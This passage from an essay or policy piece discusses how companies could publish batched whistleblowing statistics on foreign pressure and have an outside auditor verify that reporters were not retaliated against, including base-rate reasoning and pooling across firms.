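A company could publish cases in batches of at least ten. It should not publish a running total, because a rise from ten to eleven would show that one person had reported since the last update. Officials who had recently approached only one employee could then infer that this employee had reported them. For the same reason, the company should leave out countries, teams and exact dates.

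An outside auditor would have to check the figures and could not rely on the company's files alone, since a manager who had buried a report would not have filed it properly. The auditor could contact each reporter 12 months after the report, and again at 24 months if the contract protects her for two years. Counting who still works there would miss punishments short of firing, so the auditor should also ask about pay, stock and duties, and whether the company ever restored the access it took away.

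Some reporters will leave for ordinary reasons. If 10 percent of all staff leave each year, one or two departures among 14 reporters would be normal, and three or more would happen by chance about one time in six. The auditor would therefore have to ask the people who left why they left, and the company would have to release them from any agreement that stopped them from answering.

Stubben and Welch (2020), in *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems*, analysed nearly two million internal misconduct reports from more than 1,000 listed US firms. According to AIWI's summary, firms with more reports faced fewer and smaller government fines and material lawsuits. This is a correlation, and well-run firms may simply attract more reports. Managers may worry that a high number of reports will alarm investors, but a company that received 14 reports of foreign pressure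 could still reasonably present them as a sign that staff trust it.

Most companies would take years to collect 59 cases. Five companies with 12 reports each could reach that number in a year by pooling their figures through one auditor, and the larger total would also make individual reporters harder to identify. But the pooled figure would only be an average. If three of the 60 reporters had been punished, Dana couldn't tell from the 5 percent rate whether her company had punished all three. The companies could agree in advance that the auditor will name any company that breaks its promise, provided the reporter consents.
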